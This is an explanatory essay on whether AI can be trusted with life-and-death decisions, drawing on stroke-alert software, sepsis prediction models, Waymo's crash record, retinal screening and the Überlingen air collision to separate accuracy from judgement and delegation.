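# Can AI be trusted with decisions where lives are at stake? Accuracy, understanding and human judgement

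## What it means to hand a life-and-death decision to a machine

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now take part in life-and-death decisions. They read the brain scans of stroke patients, set drug doses, drive cars and help armed forces pick out targets. Philosophers, doctors, engineers and lawyers have argued for decades over whether a machine's good record is reason enough to leave such decisions to it. The question is difficult partly because people use the word "decision" for several different things that a machine might do. A case from a stroke unit helps to distinguish them.

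### From scan to treatment

A 70-year-old woman reaches an emergency department just over two hours after anyone last saw her well. The doctors suspect that a clot has blocked a large artery in her brain. If they are right, a specialist may be able to thread a catheter up from her groin and pull the clot out. This operation, called thrombectomy, does less good the longer it is delayed. She has a CT scan and then a CT angiogram, which shows the arteries.

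Her age and her delay are the medians from a trial at four hospitals in the Houston area, reported in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023). The scanners automatically sent such images to a program from the company Viz.ai, which looks for a blockage in a large artery and returned a result in under five minutes on average. If it found a blockage, it sent an alert to the phones of the stroke team, who could check the images and talk to one another in the same app before deciding whether to operate. The hospitals switched the alerts on one after another, in an order that was random for all but one of them, so the researchers could compare patients before and after. Across 243 patients, the time from arrival to the start of the operation fell by about 11 minutes, from a median of 100. Software of this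 type reached every stroke centre in England in the summer of 2024, according to NHS England's *Life changing AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025).

The program produces a prediction, which is a claim about something that nobody in the room knows yet, in this case that an artery is blocked. A recommendation goes further and proposes something to do. In its order authorising the software, the FDA, the American regulator of drugs and medical devices, describes a tool that notifies a specialist and recommends looking at the images. It does not recommend operating. The decision is the choice of what to do (operate, send the patient elsewhere, leave the clot alone), and in Houston the doctors made it. People often blur these terms. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues write that the software "arrives at a decision on the presence or absence" of a blockage, which is a prediction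 in the sense used here.

The same prediction can support opposite decisions. *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) describes a chain from data to prediction to action, where the ideal prediction is the probability of an outcome given what has been observed. A probability alone is not enough to choose an action. Suppose a small hospital uses software to estimate the probability *p* that a patient has a clot, and must decide whether to send her by ambulance to a centre that performs thrombectomies. Let *B* be the benefit of the transfer if she has a clot, and *H* the harm if she does not. On average, the transfer is worth it when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *H* / (*B* + *H*). If the possible benefit is nine times the possible harm, she should go at any probability above 10%. If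 the two are equal, she should go only above 50%. If the software gives a probability of 30%, she should therefore be transferred in the first case but not in the second.

*On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) makes the same point about a bank, where the interest rate on a loan determines how likely repayment must be for the bank to lend. A decision also affects both the person who makes it and the person it concerns, so it should be judged by different criteria from a prediction.

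The values of *B* and *H* vary from patient to patient, and a scan does not show them. In *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, Holm (2023) imagines a patient, Hannah, who might refuse the statistically best treatment because it would end an activity that is very important to her, or because her religion excludes it. Holm argues that the AI's output, however accurate, cannot settle what to do for Hannah, because that reasoning needs premises about what is good for her. Figures from practice fit this argument. In *Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England*, Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues analysed who received a thrombectomy at 26 hospitals that had installed stroke software. Each additional point on a scale of pre-stroke disability was associated with roughly half the odds of the operation, and patients aged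 90 or over had less than a quarter of the odds of the youngest. Some of that may reflect who tends to have a removable clot. But an angiogram does not show how disabled a patient was before the stroke, and doctors evidently take that into account.

Better prediction is also only one way to improve results. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2023) compares the social benefits of better predictions with those of other measures, such as giving more people access to a treatment, and calls prediction "only a small piece of the puzzle". In Houston, the quicker start made no detectable difference to how many patients were living independently after 90 days, though the trial was probably too small to show a modest one. Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, but the researchers could not determine why.

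### Degrees of delegation

Delegating a decision to a system means letting its output take effect without a person deciding the individual case. Engineers have drawn up many scales of delegation, with three to ten steps. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) presents an influential one and also distinguishes the functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can fully automate one function and have no role in another. The Houston software, for example, analysed every image without help but took no part in the operation. Four degrees of delegation are enough to describe the choice of action.

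At the lowest level of delegation, the machine only provides information. The stroke alert, for example, flags a scan that needs a doctor's attention, and the doctor decides what to do next.

A machine can also recommend a decision and leave a person to make it. Physicians entered a patient's laboratory results, allergies and kidney function into MYCIN, a program of the 1970s, and it proposed drugs for a bacterial infection. The doctor still wrote the prescription. MYCIN could also list the rules it had used to reach its recommendation. The philosopher Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, used it as an example of a computer whose competence a doctor could check case by case.

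At higher levels of autonomy, the machine acts unless somebody stops it. Cars at level 3 of the standard automation scale for road vehicles drive themselves, with a human driver as the fallback. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) compares this level to what writers on oversight call a human "on the loop", a person who can veto the machine's actions but does not have to approve them first. A patient gets no drug on MYCIN's recommendation until a doctor acts, but a level 3 car keeps driving even when its driver is distracted.

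In the most extreme case, the machine acts alone. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a registered trial in which a learning algorithm sets the dose of the anaesthetic ciprofol during surgical abortions, with no anaesthetist involved in the individual doses. The same analysis counts only 184 studies of closed-loop or adaptive systems, which adjust treatment as they go, among 8,532 registered studies of AI in health care. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) reports that no current medical system is fully autonomous, but it refers to a machine that runs a whole course of care, from image to diagnosis to follow-up. The dosing algorithm controls one quantity during an operation that doctors and patient have already chosen.

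Moor distinguishes the ability to make decisions from the power to make them. Many Americans may have the ability to make presidential decisions, but only one person at a time has the power, because others conferred it. Moor uses this distinction to answer the objection that a computer never really decides anything and that people merely use it to decide. Voters use a president to make decisions, and the president still decides. People can confer power on a computer in the same way, and Moor thought it important to say so openly, since "to delegate decision making power is to delegate control". One can accept this argument while rejecting his view of what computers are able to do. An intravenous dose set by an algorithm affects the patient whether or not one calls the algorithm's process a decision.

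A product's label does not determine how much of a decision its users delegate to it. The FDA sent health care providers a letter, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), after signs from hospitals that users might not know what their stroke software was for. The letter reminded them that these tools only flag suspicious scans, that a patient whose scan raises no alert may still have a clot, and that a specialist must still read every image. If staff at a hospital gradually came to treat the absence of an alert as an all-clear, software bought to inform them would be acting alone for patients without an alert, even though nobody had chosen to delegate the decision.

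### Accuracy, reliability, reliance, trust and stakes

Accuracy is the share of cases in which a system's output is correct by a stated standard. When the FDA announced its authorisation of the Viz.ai program, it reported that the company had compared the program's output on 300 CT images with the performance of two trained neuroradiologists. Some tasks have a clearer standard than others. Moor's example of a clear one is a bet on a horse, which either wins or does not. For MYCIN, the best available check was whether experts found its advice acceptable. They did in 75% of cases, but they sometimes disagreed with each other.

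Reliability is a tendency to be correct in actual use, so establishing it requires on-site testing and monitoring. The FDA warns in its letter that performance in clinical practice may not match the data manufacturers submit beforehand.

Reliance means acting on the expectation that something will perform as it should. A surgeon who leaves for the hospital when the alert arrives is relying on the alert. Trust requires something more, perhaps an expectation of good will, though philosophers disagree about what. Holm, following a common distinction, holds that a program can be reliable but cannot earn trust in this fuller sense because it has no motives.

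The stakes of a decision are what people may gain or lose by it, and who those people are. The stroke patient's speech, movement and life are at stake. The hospital has a stake too, because the time from arrival to operation counts towards its certification as a stroke centre.

### Narrow systems and general language models

The stroke program is a narrow system, trained for one task. Its 2022 clearance summary, reproduced by Innolitics (2022), names only two stretches of artery that the tool is meant to analyse: the end of the internal carotid and the first segment of the middle cerebral. At least 70 of the 243 patients in the Houston trial had their clot somewhere else. A general language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, learns from an enormous body of text to continue whatever text it receives, and the same model will respond to questions about a stroke, a contract or a recipe.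 No test can cover everything that users may ask of it, and its answer about a given patient can change with the wording of the case. Evidence about one kind of system therefore does not carry over to the other, so the Houston trial does not justify letting a chatbot select patients for surgery. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) points out that a language model's success on exam-style medical questions does not establish that it can act on its own in a clinic, where it has to question a patient and cope with uncertainty. Long before that, Moor noted a similar limit in DENDRAL, a chemistry program that matched the best human experts at working out the structure of certain families of molecules but was at the level of a novice or worse in most of the rest of chemistry.

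### Three questions in one

Whether AI can be trusted with decisions where lives are at stake involves three questions that must be answered separately: whether the system decides well, whether it understands what it decides, and who should be deciding.

As Moor insisted, whether a system decides well is an empirical question, and argument alone can't show that it does or doesn't. The relevant comparison is with the people who would otherwise decide, who have limits too.

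A system can perform a task well without understanding what is at stake. The stroke software finds clots, though few would say it understands what it is like to lose the power of speech. An exhausted doctor may understand that perfectly and still misread the scan. Some critics therefore do not base their objection on error rates. *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, argues that a computer that has never felt pain or feared death cannot grasp the full weight of moral reasons, so its decisions differ in nature from a person's even if they are no worse. Better test results would not answer this objection, but someone who cares only about how many patients survive may ask why it should count.

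Even if a machine is competent and in some sense understands what it is doing, the question of who should decide remains. A brilliant surgeon has no right to operate on a stranger who has refused. Moor thought the answer depended mostly on consequences. He rejected the rule that computers should never make decisions people cannot override. If computer-controlled cars killed far fewer people, and accidents soared whenever a human intervened, he argued, there would be a strong moral case for removing the override. The only decision he would never hand over was the choice of our basic goals and values and their order of priority. A later reply, *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, argues that this limit cannot be maintained, because values are intertwined with the way computers make decisions. The stroke alert, for example, needs a cut-off to answer yes or no, so before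 any doctor sees the result, the software already reflects a view of how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed clot.

Moor added that nobody can sue a computer, so people who delegate decisions to one remain responsible for asking how competent it is and what evidence shows this. When a hospital asks this about stroke software it might buy, the first answer will probably be an accuracy figure, like the result on those 300 images.

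## What an accuracy figure measures and what it leaves out

An accuracy figure combines two kinds of mistake that can have very different consequences. A test may miss a disease that a patient has, or flag one that she does not. Researchers therefore usually report both sensitivity, the share of ill people whom the test flags, and specificity, the share of healthy people whom it clears.

### Misses and false alarms

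Suppose that 10,000 people take a test for a disease that is fatal without treatment and curable with it. One hundred of them have the disease. The test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, which gives these results:

| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 495 |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,405 |

The test is right about 9,495 people, so its accuracy is 94.95%. A rule that calls everyone healthy without examining anybody is right about 9,900 people, so its accuracy is 99%, even though it misses everyone who is sick.

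Anyone who receives an alarm will want to know how likely they are to be ill. Only 90 of the 585 alarms are correct, or about 15%. This share, called the positive predictive value, depends on how common the disease is. If 1,000 of the 10,000 people had it, the same test would raise 900 correct alarms and 450 false ones, so two thirds of the alarms would be correct. Accuracy would barely change, at 94.5%.

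Many systems give a probability instead of a yes or no. Such a system is well calibrated if about 20% of the patients to whom it gives a probability of 20% turn out to be ill, and likewise for every other value. But a program that gave each of the 10,000 people a probability of 1% would also be perfectly calibrated, even though it could not tell the ill from the healthy. To measure how well a system separates the two groups, researchers often use the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen ill person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC depends only on how patients are ranked, it would stay the same if a programming error halved every probability, but a doctor who treats anyone above 10% would no longer treat a patient whose real risk is 15%.

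### How likely is likely enough

The rule for transferring the stroke patient applies to any treatment, with the harms of the two mistakes in place of the benefit and harm of the transfer. Let C(miss) be the harm of leaving an ill person untreated when she could have had treatment, and C(false alarm) the harm of treating a healthy person. The doctor should treat a patient when the probability *p* that she is ill satisfies

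*p* > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss)).

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), so the doctor should act when the probability of disease is above 1%.

Accuracy counts every error equally, so it assumes that a miss is no worse than a false alarm and puts the threshold at 50%. To compare the test with the rule that calls everyone healthy when the harms are unequal, we can count the harm of one false alarm as one unit. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the test's errors do 10 × 99 + 495 = 1,485 units of harm, against 9,900 for calling everyone healthy. But if the treatment is so dangerous that a miss is only three times as bad as a false alarm, the test does 525 units of harm and calling everyone healthy does 300, so treating people because of an alarm would do more harm than good. The two policies do equal harm when a miss is 5.5 times as bad, and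 we can't tell from the test results whether the true ratio is higher or lower than that.

### Who says how bad a miss is

The ratio is a value judgement, and philosophers of science have long argued about whether scientists should make it. They call the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk", a term from Carl Hempel. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot avoid the judgement. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more certainty that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists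 had required that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in those terms.

One objection is that scientists can report the probability and let others decide what to do about it. Rudner answered that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that it is correct, which also requires judging that the evidence is good enough. That is true, but a slightly wrong probability may do much less damage than a wrong yes or no, and a program that shows a score does leave the choice of cut-off to the hospital.

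Douglas gives a better answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Scientists also risk error when they choose a method, classify unclear data and interpret results. The people who later use the findings never see those choices, so they cannot weigh the consequences. Her example is research on whether dioxins cause cancer in laboratory animals. The toxicologists must decide how large a difference between exposed and unexposed animals counts as an effect. A stricter standard produces fewer false positives but more false negatives. To reduce both, they need a better experiment, such as one with more animals.

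Some critics would still keep values out of the estimates and bring them in through a separate, explicit analysis of the decision. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, reply that research involves trade-offs that no formal method can settle. The separation does work fairly well for the final threshold, though. The formula above is such an analysis, and anyone who uses it has to state a ratio. It does little about choices people made earlier, while collecting and labelling the data.

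In practice the supplier and the hospital may both help set the cut-off. Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the hospital in Michigan chose its own cut-off within a range that Epic had suggested. One reason to let a hospital choose is that false alarms take up time that nurses need for other patients, so a low cut-off affects more people than the patient who triggers the alarm. But a common cut-off fixes the ratio before any patient arrives. Someone like Holm's Hannah, who weighs a treatment differently from most people, can refuse the treatment but can't change the cut-off that determines whether a doctor comes to see her.

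### What a run without failures proves

When errors are very rare, a test may not find any. If *n* independent cases produce no failures, the rule of three gives a rough upper bound of 3/*n* on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. For a system with failure rate *r*, the probability of *n* cases without a failure is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *r*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *r*, ln(1 − *r*) is close to −*r*, so *r* is about 3/*n*. If the true failure rate were higher than that, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* cases would be less than 5%.

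Even if the stroke program had made no mistakes on the 300 images that Viz.ai used for its comparison, its true failure rate could still have been as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 cases without a failure. The 95% level is a convention, and Rudner's argument applies to it too. Someone who considers a failure grave enough to demand 99% confidence would need about 46,000 cases.

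The bound is also only a bound on the average across everyone in the test. If one patient in a hundred has some unusual condition, 300 cases will include about three such patients, and a system that fails on more than 60% of patients with that condition could still get all three right. More cases would solve that problem only if they resemble the ones the system will later be used on and the testers are checking the right thing.

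### The patients with asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project in which researchers at several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each factor a weight. Another method produced rules that people could read, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

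The rule was true of the data because doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma tend to seek help sooner. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent these patients home, withholding the care that had lowered their risk.

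Nobody found the asthma rule inside the neural networks, but the researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. Although they knew several ways to remove it, they could not tell what else might need fixing, so they rejected the networks and never used them to guide patient care. For example, pregnant women might also have received unusually intensive care, and a network might then have recommended sending them home too. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had the same fault, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

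Two decades later, Caruana and his colleagues trained a new kind of readable model on one of the project's data sets, covering 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom had died. The model adds up a separate risk score for each factor, such as age or temperature, and for a few pairs of factors, and people can inspect each score as a graph. It predicted deaths slightly better than logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.857 against 0.843. It also contained the asthma pattern and two similar ones that the 1990s project had not recognised. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death. Caruana and his colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care.

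An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed any of this. Researchers test such a model on patients held out of the training data, but those patients come from the same records, and the asthmatics among them had received the same intensive care. The asthma rule improves the predictions for these patients, so removing it would probably lower the model's score.

A defender of the model can reply that it correctly estimated how likely a patient was to die given the care such patients usually receive, while the hospital wanted to know how likely she would be to die if it sent her home. Caruana accepts much of this. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), he calls the original model correct for actuarial use, such as by a health insurer, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. The reply applies to more than asthma, because every patient's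 outcome depended partly on treatment, and none of the 46 factors in the data recorded it. It is also part of a broader argument for judging systems by testing them on the exact task they will perform, whether or not anyone can understand how they work.

Being able to read the model helped, but a doctor who sees the asthma graph knows only that the risk should go up, and she can't learn from the data by how much. To measure the increase, researchers would have to send asthmatics with pneumonia home and count the deaths, and Caruana notes that collecting the correct data would be unethical.

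### The same model in another hospital

Epic's first sepsis model, released in 2018, gave each patient a new score every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) checked its performance on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's internal documents. At the hospital's cut-off, the model raised alarms in 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 cases of sepsis, about two-thirds. It caught the other 843, but doctors had already given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of those patients, so the alarm could have made a difference only for those 183. The model's accuracy, meaning the share of stays it classified correctly, works out to about 80%, but a program that never raised an alarm would have reached 93% because only about 7% of the stays involved sepsis.

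The two AUC figures differ partly because each side defined sepsis differently. One of the Michigan researchers said in the university's article *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but he considered the billing codes it relied on too imprecise to matter to patients. Early choices like this concern Douglas, since a doctor who sees only the score cannot tell which definition was used.

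The model also used antibiotics as a predictor, which Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) list among the likely reasons for its poor results in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Doctors give antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so a high score may sometimes have reflected a suspicion they already had. As with asthma, the care that patients received affected the prediction.

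Performance also varied between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals that found worse results in those with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside tests of the first model produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* also found that Epic's prediction tools in general had lower and more variable results in practice than in the company's own figures.

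Epic's second version, from 2022, is considerably better. Wong's team followed it through 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems, starting when each health system put it into use. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new model beat the old one at every site. But the score at which it caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off, it would have caught fewer of its sepsis cases. At the cut-offs that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients who triggered an alarm developed sepsis.

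The 60% figure leaves out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour, when the model cannot give reliable scores if a patient has no blood count yet. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases, and counting them as missed lowers the share the model caught there from 60% to about 42%. The figure is also based on patients rather than individual scores, so a patient counts as caught if any score before the onset of sepsis crosses the cut-off, perhaps days earlier. Wong and colleagues calculate that staff who want to know whether sepsis will begin in the next 12 hours would have to deal with 21 to 35 alarms for each case.

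A system already in use is also difficult to measure because its alarms can influence the evidence. The researchers identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures. An alarm may prompt a doctor to order both, and those orders may then count as evidence that the alarm was right. The share of patients with sepsis stayed close to its earlier level at all four health systems, which suggests this effect was small. The study was not designed to show whether the alarms saved lives.

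### Errors that repeat at every site

In August 2025, by Epic's count, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 health care organisations still had the first. A doctor with a blind spot endangers her own patients, but a fault in a shared model can affect the same kind of patient in every hospital that uses it. Suppose that two doctors each miss 10% of cases and that their mistakes are independent. A patient who sees both then has a 1% chance that neither recognises her illness. In practice, doctors' mistakes are not fully independent, since doctors learn from the same textbooks. But if two hospitals run the same model with the same cut-off on the same information, they get the same result, so going to the second gives her no extra protection. A shared fault is also harder to notice, because no hospital stands out by doing better with those patients.

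One advantage of a shared model is that once somebody finds a fault, the developer can correct it everywhere, which is impossible with the habits of thousands of doctors. It is also unclear how far the sepsis model's errors overlap across health systems, because Wong and colleagues analysed each system separately and did not examine whether the model missed the same kinds of patients at each.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that the first version used the same fixed weights at every hospital, while the second trains on local records. Local training makes hospitals less likely to share identical mistakes, although some weaknesses, like the unreliable scores in the first hour, come with the design. It also gives each hospital a somewhat different model, so a good result at one is weaker evidence that the model will work at another. Wong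 and colleagues advise every hospital that adopts the model to test it on its own patients.

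## How machines have done where they already decide

An alarm from the sepsis model can help a patient only if a nurse or doctor responds to it. A driverless taxi brakes and turns without anyone's approval, so its crashes are direct evidence of how a machine performs when it acts on its own decisions. There is similar evidence from eye screening and aviation, but much less so far from language models.

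### Driverless cars

The largest record belongs to Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary that runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Waymo says its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human at the wheel by the end of June 2026. The company compares their crashes with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same places.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
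|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

The first three rows are approximate because they are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. All the counts include crashes that were somebody else's fault and injuries to people both inside and outside the taxi.

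Waymo did these calculations itself, but it used crash reports that operators must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculations. The result has also been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier comparison at 7.1 million miles, which found 80% fewer injury crashes. The figure is now 82%, after almost forty times the distance.

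To build the human benchmark, Waymo took police records and mileage estimates for passenger cars in the same counties, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. It also raised the human injury figure to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to police. Without that correction, the reduction would be roughly 74%. The weighting by district matters most in San Francisco, where the benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes expected of human drivers, but even if the city's benchmark were twice as high as it should be, the overall reduction would still be about 75%.

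Nobody can yet adjust for some differences. For example, crash rates are higher late at night, but the human mileage data do not include the time of day. The count of three serious injuries could also be slightly too low, because it depends on police reports and Waymo marks a case as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison of driverless Waymo cars and human drivers for 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read the crash reports and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Their injury crash rate was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure. The overall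 crash rate was only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the data covered few miles.

The study is not wholly independent, since the mileage came from Waymo, whose website quotes the institute's research chief among its "research partners". Waymo publishes its mileage but other operators do not, so the institute could not calculate crash rates for them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the mix of crash types across all companies. The results point the same way as Waymo's, but a mix of crash types can't show how often the cars crash.

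Waymo's record is no evidence of how safe its competitors' cars are. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The car hit her and stopped. It then pulled over, which is sensible after most collisions, but she was underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors later gave up the taxi business.

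### Too few miles to count deaths

Waymo's figures do not yet support a claim about deaths. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), between 1.1 and 1.4 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. At that rate, one would expect three or four deaths over the whole distance Waymo has driven. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. This estimate again follows from the rule of three, with a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

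Waymo's cars have driven almost that distance, and people have died in crashes involving them. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) lists three such crashes, apparently none of them the Waymo's fault. In two, according to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, a human driver struck an empty Waymo from behind. In the third, a human driver reportedly hit a pedestrian, whose body struck the side of a Waymo.

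Two of the three crashes happened before July 2026 and so fall within the 271.3 million miles. With two events instead of none, the upper bound on the rate rises from 3/*n* to about 6.3/*n*, which is 2.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. This bound is well above the human death rate, though Waymo's true rate may be far lower. Leaving out crashes that Waymo did not cause lowers the bound to 1.1, but blameless drivers would then have to be left out of the human figure too, which would also lower it. The national death rate is only a rough comparison, since it covers motorways and country roads as well as city streets. Waymo accepts that its mileage is too small to detect a difference in deaths, and does not report them separately.

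The bound also assumes that the same system drove all those miles, although Waymo has changed its software and hardware along the way. Past miles therefore provide little evidence about faults that a future update might introduce.

### Failures that don't appear in a crash rate

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. Austin's school district documented 19 violations by Waymo cars, one while a student was crossing the street, and in December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles for a software fix. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 because most of the violations had come after the company said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. Crash rates don't include these violations when the car hits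 nobody, however close it came.

A person shared the blame in one of these cases. The Waymo had stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove on. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), five other vehicles passed the bus while it was stopped.

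Also in November 2026, California barred Waymo from its freeways after several cars entered active construction zones, and the company suspended freeway driving across the country. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries to regulators, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. But the company's benchmark of human drivers leaves out freeways, so its good record on city streets could not have shown that the cars were ready for freeway driving. A second recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed a police officer's directions and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer.

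The cars in the fleet also share a model, so the same conditions can make many of them fail at once. Thubron reports in *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school* that when a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights in December 2025, Waymos stood motionless in clusters at the junctions.

### Eye screening without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, and timely treatment often prevents the blindness it can cause. Sight is usually at stake here rather than life, but machines have been giving results without a doctor for longer in this field than in almost any other part of medicine. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina without a clinician needing to look at them. The result is either a referral to an eye specialist or an instruction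 to come back in a year.

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) had tested the program on 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care sites, where staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures. Experts elsewhere graded more detailed images of the same eyes without seeing the program's results. Among the 819 patients with usable data, the program detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease (a sensitivity of about 87%) and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 who did not (a specificity of about 90%). Abràmoff founded the company that makes the program, which is a reason for caution, though the researchers had fixed their targets in advance.

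Two studies from 2025 were larger. Brant and colleagues evaluated a Google program that had screened about 600,000 patients at 45 sites in India. Specialists regraded a sample of roughly 1% of the patients, and the program had caught 97% of those with the most advanced disease, with a specificity of 96%. Rudnicka and colleagues ran eight commercial programs on stored images from about 200,000 screening visits in north-east London. All eight caught more than 95% of the most severe cases. For the broader group of patients who might need treatment, sensitivity ranged from about 84% to 99%, so here too, evidence for one product does not carry over to another. Both studies measured agreement with human graders and did not follow patients to find out who kept their sight.

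### Two lessons from aviation

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft through their radio transponders. If two airliners are about to collide, their systems coordinate so that one crew gets an order to climb and the other gets an order to descend. The pilots carry out the orders.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a DHL cargo plane were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was covering two workstations, and maintenance had disabled some of his warning systems and telephone lines. He noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the planes' automatic collision-avoidance system, TCAS, instructed the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The DHL crew followed TCAS, but the Russian crew followed the controller, who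 repeated his instruction without knowing what TCAS had ordered. Both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board, many of them children.

The German investigators found that the international rules for when TCAS and a controller give conflicting instructions were incomplete and partly contradictory. A near miss between two Japanese airliners 17 months earlier had exposed the same problem. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body for air transport, then made clear that pilots must follow the TCAS order even when a controller instructs otherwise, unless following it would endanger the aircraft.

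Pilots have good reasons to follow TCAS over the controller. It does one narrow task and measures the other plane directly, while the controller may be working from an older radar picture. It also coordinates the two crews. A pilot who overrides it endangers both aircraft, because the order to the other crew is based on the assumption that he will comply. A rule of "follow it unless you know better" would have done little good at Überlingen, where the Russian crew had a human expert telling them to descend.

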